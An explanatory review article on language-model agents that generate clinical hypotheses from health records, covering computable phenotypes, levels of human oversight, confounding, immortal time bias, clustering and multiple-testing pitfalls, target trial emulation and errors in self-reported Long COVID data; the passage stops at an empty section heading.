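# Human Oversight of Language Models That Generate Clinical Hypotheses from Patient Records

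## How language models turn patient records into clinical hypotheses

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, test results, drugs and clinical notes. Hospitals use these records for treatment and billing, and researchers reuse them to study who falls ill, how diseases progress and which patients do better on which drug. Since about 2023, researchers have given parts of this research to large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write both prose and computer code. In the most automated setups, a model receives a few thousand records, proposes a clinical hypothesis, looks for evidence, changes the variables it works with, tests again and writes a report. The report may describe a new subgroup of patients within a disease, or a link between a treatment and an outcome. Which parts of this process need a human expert depends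 on the task and is disputed.

### Phenotypes and how experts build them

In clinical research, a phenotype is a condition or trait as a study defines it, such as "type 2 diabetes". A computable phenotype is a rule that a computer can apply to recorded data to identify patients with the condition, without a clinician reading each file. Richesson, Wiley and colleagues use diabetes as their example in *Electronic Health Records–Based Phenotyping*. A rule for it can use a diagnosis code (E11 and its subdivisions in the coding system that American hospitals use), a prescription for a drug such as metformin, and a result of 6.5% or more for HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The rule may require any one of these or all of them, and may add further criteria, such as no history of type 1 diabetes.

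Somebody therefore has to choose how to define a disease in the records. In 2024 *Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality on Identifying Patients* compared five definitions of type 2 diabetes. One used only diagnosis codes over two years, three combined codes, drugs and laboratory results within set periods, and the last used all three kinds of data under loose criteria. A patient whose only evidence of diabetes is a diagnosis code can meet one definition and not another. Meeting a definition also does not prove that the patient has the disease. As Richesson and colleagues point out, a record contains what clinicians noticed, interpreted and wrote down about people who were able and willing to come in, and its codes partly serve reimbursement.

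Researchers therefore test a rule by chart review, in which experts read the full files of a sample of patients and decide who really has the condition. *Computable phenotypes for research using real-world data* (Conte, Schlaeger and colleagues, 2026) describes an intensive care trial whose team wanted to detect new disturbances of heart rhythm. Their rule looked for an electrical procedure that resets the heart or for newly prescribed rhythm drugs. Chart review found such a disturbance in 9% of the sampled patients. The rule caught 42% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 76% of the others (its specificity). Only about one flag in six was right (its positive predictive value), because unaffected patients outnumbered affected ones ten to one.

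The charts also showed why the rule had wrongly flagged some patients. Some had come to intensive care because of a rhythm disturbance, so it was not new. Some had received lidocaine, a rhythm drug, to dull the sting of an anaesthetic injection. Others were taking oral amiodarone, another rhythm drug, before surgery without having had a disturbance. The investigators rewrote the rule to ignore the first 24 hours, lidocaine given by an anaesthetist and oral amiodarone, then began a second round of review.

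Several such rounds take months. In *Standardizing phenotypic algorithms for the classification of degenerative rotator cuff tear*, Herzberg, Garduno-Rapp and colleagues (2025) went through five rounds and more than 4,500 charts to define one shoulder injury. For the final validation, two reviewers read each chart without knowing how the rule had labelled it, and an orthopaedic surgeon settled their disagreements. The finished rules that used only codes were right about 90% of the time, compared with 31% for a single diagnosis code, a shortcut used in earlier genetic studies. Preparation can be as slow as review. In *SHREC*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2026) report that experts had to go through 6,569 recorded concepts by hand to see which matched 151 symptoms for one Long COVID phenotype. Rules also go out of date. When *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk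 score* (2022) reused a diabetes rule from 2011, the researchers had to add a new generation of diagnosis codes and every diabetes drug that had since come on the market.

### From drafting rules to running studies

Pungitore and colleagues argue that people should hand the repetitive reading to language models and keep the complex judgements for themselves. The first attempts instead used models to write the rules. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, Chao Yan, Wei-Qi Wei and colleagues asked the October 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Bard for rules to identify patients with type 2 diabetes, dementia and hypothyroidism. The two GPT models picked suitable codes, tests and drugs, but their rules also contained wrong code types, imprecise laboratory thresholds and logic that included too many or too few patients. In 2024, Wei's team recommended the rules as a starting point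 for experts. Those models are now long out of date. In October 2026, Ye, Lee and colleagues found in *Richer database context improves LLM-generated EHR phenotyping algorithms* that every diabetes query from eight newer systems ran on real hospital data once the prompt described the database in detail, though the queries still labelled too many patients as diabetic.

Other groups moved from generating rules to automating whole studies. They built agents, which are language models that plan, run code and use the results to choose the next step. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes an early agent, built on ChatGPT, that turned a dataset into a finished manuscript in 17 steps and about an hour. One of its datasets held 253,680 responses to an American health survey that included questions on diabetes.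 Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents that propose, criticise and refine biomedical hypotheses, followed in 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2026) reports that some of the system's drug candidates for a form of leukaemia held up in laboratory tests on cells. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues counted 557 studies of medical agents by July 2026. Most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations and old data, and little came from routine care.

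### The hypothesis loop

Take an invented group: 6,000 adults with type 2 diabetes, all patients of one hospital network. An agent has access to their records.

The process begins with choosing a question, such as why blood sugar control gets worse in some of these patients. Whoever chooses it also decides which outcome matters, in which patients, and whether the answer would be worth having. A clinician, the model, or both together can make this choice. Ifargan and colleagues' system can either accept a research goal or invent one. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes CARIS, a system in which the user and the model share the choice, with a chatbot that questions the user and drafts the study plan from the answers.

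Next the agent extracts evidence. It pulls HbA1c results, prescriptions and visits to a dietitian from the records, and someone has to decide what counts as a visit and what a blank means. A missing HbA1c result may mean that the patient was doing well or went to another clinic. Models can make mistakes at this step without any visible fault in the code. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *OpenScientist*, tested an agent of the same name on dementia data. In early runs, it read empty cells as zeros and so counted people without a brain scan as having a negative one. A data specialist who knows the local system is the natural person to settle such points, because general medical knowledge would not reveal some of them. In the intensive-care trial, for example, Conte and colleagues report that bed records overstated the length of treatment because patients who were ready to leave stayed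 in their beds until a place opened on another ward.

The third step is to revise the features, the variables that the agent builds from the data. Suppose it first compares patients who have ever seen a dietitian with those who never have, and finds no difference. It then replaces that feature with the number of dietitian visits so far, and finds that patients with more visits have higher HbA1c. This step involves deciding which variables to add or discard, and when to stop. A model can make these decisions alone. *FeatEHR-LLM* (2026) describes one that writes features over several rounds from a description of the database, without seeing any patient's record. Its features beat the comparison methods on seven of eight prediction tasks, but its developers want experts to check the logic for invented steps and for the treatment of missing data before any clinical use. Stopping rules vary. OpenScientist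 runs ten cycles by default, whereas the loop in *LLM-Augmented Computational Phenotyping of Long Covid* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), in which people help to revise the hypothesis, ends when evidence and hypothesis agree. The choice matters because a loop that runs until it finds agreement has no obvious way to report that there was nothing to find.

The agent then runs a statistical test. It might compare HbA1c across visit counts while adjusting for age and years since diagnosis. A statistician could fix the comparison and adjustments before anyone looks at the data, or the model could choose them as it goes. How well a model works alone depends a good deal on how broad the task is. Ifargan and colleagues had their 2024 system repeat a published study that compared several methods of predicting how deep a breathing tube should go in a child. The system failed in 90% of runs when given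 the full goal, and in 10% to 20% when given fewer methods to compare. With two or three one-sentence comments from a person, mostly on the code, it produced accurate papers even on the harder goals. A high score does not remove the need for this kind of review. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-MD-bench*, ran four agents on 15 medical modelling tasks and concluded that performance on the main target is not enough to judge a clinical model.

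Last, somebody interprets the result and decides how to state it in the report. The same numbers could be reported as "patients with more dietitian visits had higher HbA1c" or as "dietitian visits do not help." One of the five papers that Ifargan's system wrote from the health survey contained a correct analysis but conclusions that went beyond it. Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, treat interpretation as one of three places where errors enter an automated study. The others are the translation of the question into data fields, and the code, which may depart from the study plan. Their software links every factual claim to the code and result behind it, and deletes or rewrites claims it cannot link. It allows a descriptive analysis to support a claim of association but blocks causal claims that lack the necessary study design. They add that passing such checks is not by itself evidence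 that a finding is clinically or statistically correct.

### Who watches, and how closely

People can supervise these decisions more or less closely. The closest supervision is a human in the loop, where someone must approve or change every step before the system goes on. A diabetes specialist in that position would see the agent swap "ever saw a dietitian" for "number of visits so far" and could ask why. This takes a lot of attention, because ten cycles of five steps require fifty approvals for a single question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which ranks agents by the role they leave to the user, lists disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem. Engaged experts can also miss things. Kim and colleagues report that experts reviewed and revised the ethics applications drafted by CARIS over three or four rounds and made 19 corrections, most of them to study design,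 analysis and plans for checking validity. Two of the three finished documents still lacked statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance.

An auditor checks a sample after the fact. For the invented group, the auditor might open 100 of the 6,000 charts to see whether those patients have diabetes and whether the dietitian visits took place. Auditing is well suited to finding errors that recur from patient to patient, such as a misread code. To find out which features the agent tried and abandoned, the auditor would also need the agent's logs, because patient charts don't contain that history.

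A person who reads only the final report sees the least of the analysis. The reader of the diabetes report learns that HbA1c rises with the number of visits but may never learn of the comparison that showed nothing. Some systems try to make up for this. The papers from Ifargan's system can link each number to the line of code that produced it, so a reader can confirm where a figure came from, but the links don't show whether it was a sensible figure to calculate.

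### Labels, associations and claims about cause

What the person should check also depends on the loop's output, and a single run can produce three different things. One is a label, such as "This patient has type 2 diabetes." An expert can check it by reading the chart or, better, by ordering a new blood test. How strict the check must be depends on how the label will be used. In a back-pain trial that Conte and colleagues describe, a rough rule was good enough to pick out possible participants, because a physical therapist telephoned those who were interested and confirmed that they qualified. A rule that monitors a treatment's safety needs a stricter check because no one confirms its labels afterward.

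"Patients with more dietitian visits have higher HbA1c" is an association across patients. Even if every label in the data is correct, the association may still have arisen by chance, either in these 6,000 people or because the agent tried many features before one worked. Reading more charts will not settle whether it did. One useful check is to look for the same pattern in patients from another hospital, whose records the agent has not used. Another is to give the agent scrambled data, called a negative control, in which any finding must be false. Roberts and colleagues used both checks on hypotheses about a blood cancer.

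The claim that dietitian visits make blood sugar worse is causal, and here it is almost certainly wrong. Doctors refer patients to a dietitian when their blood sugar is already getting worse, so worsening disease leads to both the visits and the high HbA1c. This is confounding, where a third factor creates a link between two others. It can occur even when the labels are perfect, and the association may appear in every hospital because doctors everywhere refer patients for this reason. To test the claim, researchers would have to assign visits at random, or compare patients who saw a dietitian with patients who were equally likely to be referred but did not see one. The second method depends on assumptions about why doctors refer patients, and the records may not contain the reasons.

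## Theory: what patient records alone cannot prove

### One table, several causes

Doctors' reasons for a referral matter so much because different causes can produce the same numbers. *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem* (D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett, 2023) demonstrates this with four small datasets that differ only in the process that generated the numbers. Each contains an exposure, an outcome and a third measured variable. In all four, the outcome rises by about one unit for each unit of exposure, the third variable correlates at 0.7 with the exposure, and the scatter plots don't show which process produced which dataset.

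In one dataset, the third variable is a confounder because it raises both the exposure and the outcome. Adjusting for it, which roughly means comparing patients with similar values of it, gives the true effect of 0.50. In another dataset, the exposure and the outcome both raise the third variable. In the paper's medical example, salt intake (the exposure) and blood pressure (the outcome) both raise protein in the urine. The true effect there is 1, but adjusting gives 0.55. The two adjusted results are almost identical, but the second understates the true effect by nearly half. An agent cannot determine from the numbers alone which dataset it has.

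Adjusting only for variables measured before the exposure gives the right answer in three of the four datasets and is off by 0.12 in the fourth. An agent can follow this rule because health records carry dates. But the rule does not help with a confounder that nobody recorded. Without that column, the analyst gets a slope of 1, and no calculation can correct it to 0.5. The reasons for sending a patient to a dietitian are often unrecorded confounders of this kind.

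Theorists have proved that this situation is normal and not limited to the four invented datasets. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) summarises a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that in almost every causal model, observational data alone do not determine the effects of interventions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, studied the harder question of what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment, which even experiments generally cannot answer. No statistical test can verify the assumptions that would make it answerable, even if the analyst knows the time order of all the variables. Causal claims from records can still be worth making, but part of the argument has to come from outside the data, for instance from a clinician who knows how referrals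 work in that hospital.

A laboratory value appears in a health record only if somebody ordered the test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lactate, a blood test that doctors may order when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Analysts often fill the blank for an untested patient with a code such as −1. A model can then use the code itself to predict deaths, because it marks patients whose doctors saw no need for the test. Shahin and colleagues prove that if ordering depends on the lactate level, the data cannot determine how much of the predictive information comes from the result and how much from the decision to order the test, because the levels of untested patients are unknown and many different values would fit. An agent could therefore report a "high-lactate subgroup" that largely reflects which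 patients their doctors were worried about.

### Counts that contain time

Features that count events can mislead even when no confounder has been left out. In a hypothetical study, 1,000 frail patients receive a vaccine that has no effect. Each patient gets a dose on entering the study and another every six months while alive, up to five doses. In every six-month period, a tenth of the surviving patients die. After thirty months, the 344 patients with one to four doses are all dead, because only death stops a patient from receiving all five. Of the 656 who received a fifth dose, about 590 are alive. An agent that groups patients by final dose count will find 100% mortality below five doses and 10% at five.

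Anyone who receives a fifth dose at month 24 must have survived until then, a problem researchers call immortal time bias. In *Analytical challenges in estimating the effect of exposures*, Evans, Pike and colleagues (2021) faced this problem when studying whether moves between wards affected survival in 1,676 hospital patients with bloodstream infections. They recorded at most one move a day, so a patient who died on day 3 could have moved at most three times, while one who died on day 7 could have moved up to seven times. To correct for this, they gave each patient one row of data per day and updated the count of moves daily. The model then compares patients who are alive on the same day by how many times they have moved so far.

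The error can also make the useless vaccine look harmful. Suppose the outcome is a chronic diagnosis that a doctor can enter at any visit. Patients with five doses have usually been under observation longer, so they have had more chances to receive the diagnosis.

These mistakes are common and large. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a Canadian study of 22,620 patients who had left hospital after treatment for chronic lung disease. The investigators counted anyone who filled a prescription for inhaled steroids within 90 days as a user, and they found 29% fewer deaths among users. But a patient who died in the first week had little time to fill a prescription and so would usually have counted as a non-user. In *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026) compare two analyses of an ovarian cancer chemotherapy. The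 analysis with immortal time gave a hazard ratio (the rate of events with treatment divided by the rate without it) of 0.56, a large apparent benefit. A corrected design gave 1.12, which was compatible with no effect and with the result of a randomised trial. They also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which over 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned timing. Trained researchers routinely make this mistake, so expert oversight does not rule it out.

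Clinicians are most likely to notice immortal-time bias when the result is absurd. In *Infectious Burden and Immortal-Time Bias During AML Induction* (2026), leukaemia patients who developed an infection during treatment appeared to die at less than half the rate of the others. Five of the six early deaths had occurred before any infection could appear in the record. Any haematologist would doubt that infection improves survival. In a vaccine study, the same bias produces a benefit that most doctors expect, so they have much less reason to look for a mistake.

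### Groups that differ by construction

If researchers assign each of 6,000 patients a random number between 0 and 100 and split the patients at 50, the average will be about 25 in the lower group and 75 in the upper. Any standard test will find this difference highly significant, because the number defined the groups. For the same reason, an agent that forms subgroups from a symptom score cannot use the difference in symptom scores as evidence that the subgroups are real.

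The problem is harder to see when the groups are defined by a clustering algorithm, a program that sorts patients by similarity. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, generated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points from a single random cloud, and had an algorithm divide each dataset into three clusters. A standard test found differences between clusters far more often than its stated error rate allows. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, examined standard intervals that should contain the true difference between two clusters 90% of the time. The intervals did so in 91% of datasets with a strong signal, but in only 37% of datasets with no real signal.

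Forming the clusters in half of the patients and testing them in the other half does not solve the problem either, as Gao and colleagues show. The analyst still has to assign the second half to clusters using the same measurements that the test then compares. Their own method takes into account which gaps between clusters would have led the algorithm to produce those clusters. In one of their examples, the averages of two clusters were 4 units apart, but the algorithm would have produced those clusters only if the gap was at least 2.8. A gap of 4 is therefore much less surprising than it would be if the gap could have been as small as zero.

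Researchers often defend a subgroup by showing that it is stable, meaning that the same groups return when they rerun the algorithm on random subsets of patients. This is weak evidence. Adult blood pressure, for example, varies smoothly from low to high, but an algorithm set to find two groups will cut near the middle every time, because that makes the groups tightest. The cut is repeatable even though there are not two kinds of patient. Even Gao and colleagues' corrected test would not establish whether there are two kinds, since the upper half really does have higher blood pressure. The algorithm can also subdivide a real group. In *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026), an algorithm that had to find three clusters in data with two true groups cut one of the groups in half. A cluster may also be stable because it follows hospital routine, such as which patients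 get a lactate test.

Evidence for a disease subtype must therefore come from information that was not used to form the groups. It must also show differences that a ranking by severity would not predict, because sicker patients differ from healthier ones in almost every way. If a drug helped one group and harmed another at equal severity, that would be much better evidence than finding the same groups in a tenth rerun of the analysis.

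### A thousand hypotheses

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its tests detect 80% of real effects (80% power) and have a false-positive rate of 5%. It will find 40 of the 50 true effects, but it will also report 5% of the 950 false hypotheses, about 48, as true. Only 46% of the roughly 88 positive findings are true, although every test met the usual standard.

If the false-positive rate rises to 10%, as it easily can when the agent tries two versions of a feature and keeps the better one, the 40 true findings stay the same, but the number of false ones rises to 95 and the share of true findings falls to 30%. The same arithmetic explains why most of the heart-rhythm rule's flags were wrong in the intensive care trial. Experiments on AI analysts have measured how far their actual false-positive rates depart from 5%.

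The share of hypotheses that are true at the start has an even larger effect. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, the agent would report 400 true findings and 25 false ones, so 94% would be right. Clinicians therefore have a reason to screen hypotheses before testing, if they can tell likely ones from unlikely ones. An agent that generates ten times as many hypotheses of lower quality reduces the share that are true.

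Statisticians can also make each test stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which would almost eliminate false positives here but would miss more of the true effects. It also requires counting every test. If an agent revises its features ten times but reports one test, the reader will divide by too small a number. Even with the right count, the correction doesn't fix the estimated size of the top finding, because candidates often rank first partly through luck. In Neufeld and colleagues' simulations without any real signal, the standard 90% interval for the top candidate contained the true value less than 1% of the time.

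All of this counts only errors due to chance. The link between dietitian visits and high HbA1c would count as a "true" finding because the association exists. A larger database makes such confounded links easier to detect, so adding patients can increase the number of misleading reports.

### The missing experiment

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) uses the success of coding agents to explain what goes wrong in data analysis. A coding agent writes a program and runs it to see whether it passes its tests, and this run is the experiment. A wrong program fails, so each round removes candidates and the agent gets closer to one that works.

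An agent can analyse patient data with code that works perfectly and still make a false medical claim. If the result is disappointing, the agent can change the exclusions, the adjustments or the statistical model and run the analysis again. Each defensible variant adds another explanation that fits the data, and only a new measurement can rule out the earlier ones. Fa and Culjak conclude that agents' findings should count as hypotheses until an experiment confirms them, and that more capable agents make the problem worse because they produce plausible analyses faster. To illustrate this, they had two agents reach opposite conclusions about vitamin D and depression from the same survey.

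The gap can persist even when a system checks its hypotheses in more than one way. *A phenotype-driven and evidence-governed framework for knowledge graph enrichment and hypotheses discovery* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes a system that clusters people into phenotypes, infers the direction of cause and effect from observational data, and has a language model write hypotheses that fit the result. The system then checks the hypotheses against the structures it inferred and against published papers. The first check reuses the data that suggested the hypotheses. The papers are more independent, but the system favours relationships that few papers have examined, and these are the ones the literature is least able to refute.

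Fa and Culjak contrast software and medicine somewhat too sharply. Software tests miss bugs, and existing data can refute some medical claims, for instance when a pattern fails to appear in a second hospital or also appears in scrambled data. Fa and Culjak accept part of this. They want agents to use easily run analyses to try to refute a claim before anyone publishes it, and they point to POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues built in 2025 to run a sequence of such attempts while controlling the overall false-positive rate. But POPPER works only on existing databases, so it can reject a claim that the data contradict but not a confounded claim that is consistent with all of them.

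### What the replies restore

*Held-out cohorts.* The easiest check, retesting on another hospital's patients, works well against chance findings. If that hospital retests the 88 findings from the example at the 5% level with the same power, about 32 true findings and 2 false ones will pass, so 93% of those that pass will be true. The agent has to fix the hypothesis and the analysis before the retest, or the second cohort will be just another dataset to search.

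Errors that both hospitals share will also pass, including the confounded dietitian result and the false benefit of a fifth dose. Disagreement between hospitals is hard to interpret too. In a worked example by Shahin and colleagues, a lactate-based warning flags patients in two hospitals, and 68% of flagged patients die in one and 77% in the other. The disease may work identically in both, with more of the flagged patients in the second hospital truly having sepsis. Or the patients may be alike and the care may differ, so that moving a patient from the first hospital to the second would raise the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points. Both explanations produce exactly the same records. About 340 flagged patients per hospital are enough to detect the gap, but no number of additional records of the same kind can show which explanation is correct.

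Agreement also does not prove that the biology is the same, because differences in care could offset differences in biology. Shahin and colleagues grant that exact cancellation would be unusual, so agreement is still some evidence. They also identify data that could settle the question under stated conditions. One example is a test performed on every patient with the same assay at every site, if it captures all the physiology that affects the outcome.

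*Natural experiments.* Sometimes an outside event changes treatment for reasons unrelated to the patients' health. Suppose a clinic's only dietitian goes on leave for six months. Patients due for a referral in that period miss it, and an analyst can compare them with patients who were due just before. This provides some of the benefits of random assignment, including protection against unrecorded confounders. Shahin and colleagues similarly recommend deliberately varying who gets a laboratory test. The analyst must still assume that nothing else changed during those months. The comparison also covers only the patients whom the event affected, and for many questions no such event exists. An agent can search the records for such events, but a person who worked in the clinic is more likely to know, for example, that a new diabetes drug arrived in the same month.

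In *target trial emulation*, researchers write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as they can in existing records. The protocol specifies who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as an outcome. The main benefit is that the groups being compared share a starting point, often called time zero. To remove the useless vaccine's false benefit, an analyst would take patients who are alive and due for a fifth dose at month 24, compare those who take it with those who don't, and count deaths only from that day.

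Hansford and colleagues recount how an observational study found less heart disease among women already taking postmenopausal hormone therapy, while a later randomised trial found more among women assigned to start it. Women whom the treatment had harmed early were less likely to be among the current users. Other researchers reanalysed the same observational data, comparing women who started treatment with women who didn't, and, like the trial, found more heart disease among those who started.

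In *Effect of a Third COVID-19 Vaccine Dose*, Shen, Shahn and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Long COVID, symptoms that persist for months after infection. They began a new comparison each month for 16 months, so 4,044 adults contributed 18,930 entries. After a year, 4.9% of those with a third dose and 4.5% of those without had developed the condition, a difference that chance could easily explain. The groups had differed considerably at the start. Among people who took the dose, 72% had a college degree, compared with 57% of the others, and fewer had trouble affording food. Statistical weighting removed most of these differences, but it can adjust only for characteristics that a study has measured. The design also cannot correct errors in the symptoms that participants report.

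Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, argues that even "emulation" is too strong a word. Doctors decide on statins for older patients based partly on frailty and life expectancy, which databases rarely contain. Other confounders are recorded unreliably. At one New York hospital, more than half of patients had implausible changes in smoking status, such as from current smoker to never smoked. Patients and doctors also know who is receiving the treatment, which can affect how closely they look for an outcome. Vart cites a comparison of emulations with real trials in which 28% disagreed on statistical significance, rising to half where researchers could not closely reproduce the trial's design. Vart likens that last figure to a coin flip, which is too harsh because the emulation and trial results in that group still had a correlation of 0.53, but emulations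 with that level of agreement are far from a substitute for a trial.

*Automated laboratories.* Fa and Culjak expect the gap to close once agents can design experiments and have robots run them. They cite a 2025 project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory to make proteins more cheaply. Such experiments can show that a hypothesis about a protein or a cell is wrong, just as running code can reveal a coding agent's mistakes. However, much of what agents propose from patient records concerns whole people in a health system, and a drug that works on cells may still fail in patients. A randomised trial of dietitian visits would still require recruiting patients, obtaining their consent and waiting months for the blood tests.

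## Measurement studies: self-reported symptoms and diseases without a test

There is no blood test for Long COVID, so researchers depend on what patients say about their fatigue, breathlessness or poor concentration. An agent that works on Long COVID data starts with any errors in those answers. The same problem arises when nobody checks the past infections, vaccine doses and diagnoses that patients report.

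### Patients' answers beside codes and blood tests

RECOVER, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, surveys thousands of adults about their symptoms every three months. Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*, compared the survey answers of 1,501 participants with their health records. Of these participants, 376 were highly symptomatic according to their answers. Doctors had entered the diagnosis code for Long COVID for 57 of the 376 (a sensitivity of 15%) and for 32 of the other 1,125. The survey and the code agree on 77% of participants, mainly because both leave most people unlabelled. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, works out at about 0.17.

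Sensitivity rose to 34% when the definition also included an older code that doctors used before the Long COVID code existed. A statistical model using more than 900 features of the records had a sensitivity of 47%, and 65% of the people it flagged were highly symptomatic according to the survey.

A note about fatigue in a patient's record is also self-report, selected and reworded by a clinician. Codes for malaise and fatigue appeared in the records of 62% of the highly symptomatic participants and 28% of the others. No instrument produced those entries; a patient mentioned being tired, and a clinician decided whether to write it down and under what heading. Castro and colleagues suggest that clinicians rarely enter the Long COVID code for reasons including unfamiliarity, uncertainty and billing practices, and they suspect that some symptoms are recorded under mood or sleep disorders instead.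 An agent that checks a survey answer against the notes may therefore find only the same complaint from the same patient, rather than independent evidence.

Blood tests are more independent, but they don't establish who is ill. Yoon, Li and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma Therapy*, followed 281 people for about 18 months after they were hospitalized with COVID-19. More than half still had at least one symptom. Participants' markers of inflammation had improved since admission, but the size of the change was generally not associated with symptoms. In the RECOVER records, highly symptomatic people were more likely to have a normal result for C-reactive protein, one of those markers (65% against 46%), and also more likely to have a high one. The most likely explanation is that doctors had ordered more tests for them, as they do with lactate when they suspect sepsis.

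RECOVER did have a laboratory test for one exposure, past infection. In *Development of a Definition of Postacute Sequelae of SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, Thaweethai, Jolley and colleagues (2023) moved volunteers who knew of no infection into the infected group if their blood contained antibodies from an infection. Antibodies fade and some people never produce many, so the uninfected group probably still included people who had been infected without knowing it.

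### Memory, reporting habits and who takes part

Self-report can go wrong in different ways, which need different remedies. The most obvious problem is poor recall. Gottlieb, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Differences in Long COVID severity by duration of illness*, asked people 18 to 40 months after their first infection how many vaccine doses they had received and, if they thought they had Long COVID, which infection it had followed. Some people will misremember. If sick and healthy people forget equally, the errors mostly make differences between the groups harder to detect. Recall bias is worse. People who are ill may search their memories for a cause, and so report more past exposures than healthy people with the same history. Asking about a short period helps; Yoon and colleagues, for example, asked only about symptoms in the past week.

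The wording of a survey question can affect results in ways that look like a medical finding. In Gottlieb and colleagues' survey, of the 1,059 people who had or had once had Long COVID, only 65 (6%) had recovered. *Long COVID and recovery among US adults* (Shah, 2026) reports recovery in nearly six in ten. The two groups differ, but the questions may differ too. Gottlieb and colleagues asked participants whether they thought they *have* Long COVID, and someone who has recovered can truthfully answer no.

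People also differ in how readily they report a symptom. In Yoon and colleagues' study, women's odds of reporting fever or fatigue were about three times men's, and their odds were also higher for every other group of symptoms. Women may have been sicker, or men may have mentioned less, but the survey doesn't provide enough information to tell which.

Reporting habits can make two unrelated things appear linked. *Post-Acute Sequelae of COVID-19 at 12 Months in Hospitalized Patients* (Lora Mantilla, Parra-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) followed 869 Colombian patients. Among those who had received a vaccine, Long COVID was more common in people who recalled a bad reaction to it (48%) than in people who did not (37%). The researchers suggest that an overactive immune system could cause both. But patients reported both at the same follow-up, so reporting habits could also explain the link. Suppose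 half of all people report things readily, so that 60% of them mention a vaccine reaction and 50% mention lasting symptoms, while in the other half the figures are 30% and 20%. Within each half, reactions and symptoms are unrelated. In the whole group, however, 40% of those with a reaction report lasting symptoms, against 31% of those without. Reporting habits alone produce this 9-point gap, which is close to the 11-point gap in the Colombian study, though neither explanation is proved.

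Selection also distorts results, even when every answer is accurate. Thaweethai and colleagues counted Long COVID in two groups who had caught the virus in the Omicron period and answered questions about their symptoms 6 to 15 months later. Among people who joined the study within 30 days of infection, before they could know how they would fare, 10% were counted as having Long COVID. The figure was 17% among those who joined later, when people with lasting symptoms had more reason to volunteer. The gap was similar among fully vaccinated people (9.7% and 16%), so vaccination does not explain it.

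Relying on shared records also skews the sample. Only 11% of eligible RECOVER participants had contributed theirs to Castro and colleagues' study, and these people were older, more often white and more educated than the rest. Records also overrepresent people who go to the doctor. Brannock, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Long COVID risk and pre-COVID vaccination in an EHR-based cohort study*, used a model that identifies Long COVID partly by how much care patients use. If vaccinated people see doctors more often, the model will label more of them as having Long COVID, which would hide some of the vaccine's benefit.

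### What wrong labels do to a comparison

A questionnaire that works equally well in two groups can still understate the risk ratio between them. For example, if 200 of 1,000 people in one group have a condition and 100 of 1,000 in another do, the true risk ratio is 2. A questionnaire with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% finds 160 of the 200 cases in the first group and wrongly labels 80 of the 800 other people as cases, so the observed rate is 24%. In the second group, it finds 80 of the 100 cases and wrongly labels 90 of the 900 other people, so the observed rate is 17%. The observed risk ratio is therefore about 1.4.

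A questionnaire that is more accurate for one group than another can create a false difference between them. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a condition, and that the questionnaire's specificity is 90% for both. Men admit to symptoms less readily, so its sensitivity is 70% for men and 90% for women. The questionnaire would classify 160 men and 180 women as having the condition. An agent would find a risk ratio of 0.89 for men compared with women and might report that being male is protective.

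Differences in specificity often distort comparisons more than differences in sensitivity do. If 10% of both men and women have the condition and sensitivity is 80% for both, but specificity is 95% for men and 90% for women, the observed rates are 12.5% and 17%, a ratio of 0.74 when the true ratio is 1. The five-point difference in specificity distorts the ratio more than the earlier twenty-point difference in sensitivity because specificity affects the 90% of people who don't have the condition.

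If the error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the truth. The observed rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of unaffected people times the false-positive rate. Rearranged:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first group, that is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 0.14 ÷ 0.70, which is 20%.

The formula's accuracy depends on its inputs. If an analyst corrects the men's 16% and the women's 18% using the average sensitivity of 80%, the rates become 8.6% and 11.4%. Their ratio is then 0.75, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected ratio of 0.89.

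A hypothesis loop cannot work out the correct sensitivity and specificity from the labels it is studying. An observed rate of 24% fits a true rate of 20% with the questionnaire above, a true rate of 24% with a perfect questionnaire, or a true rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 80% equally well. Somebody has to examine a sample of people by a better method, separately in each group that the study compares. Chart review can serve as that method for many diseases, but for Long COVID it again depends on whether the clinician recorded the fatigue.

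### The RECOVER score

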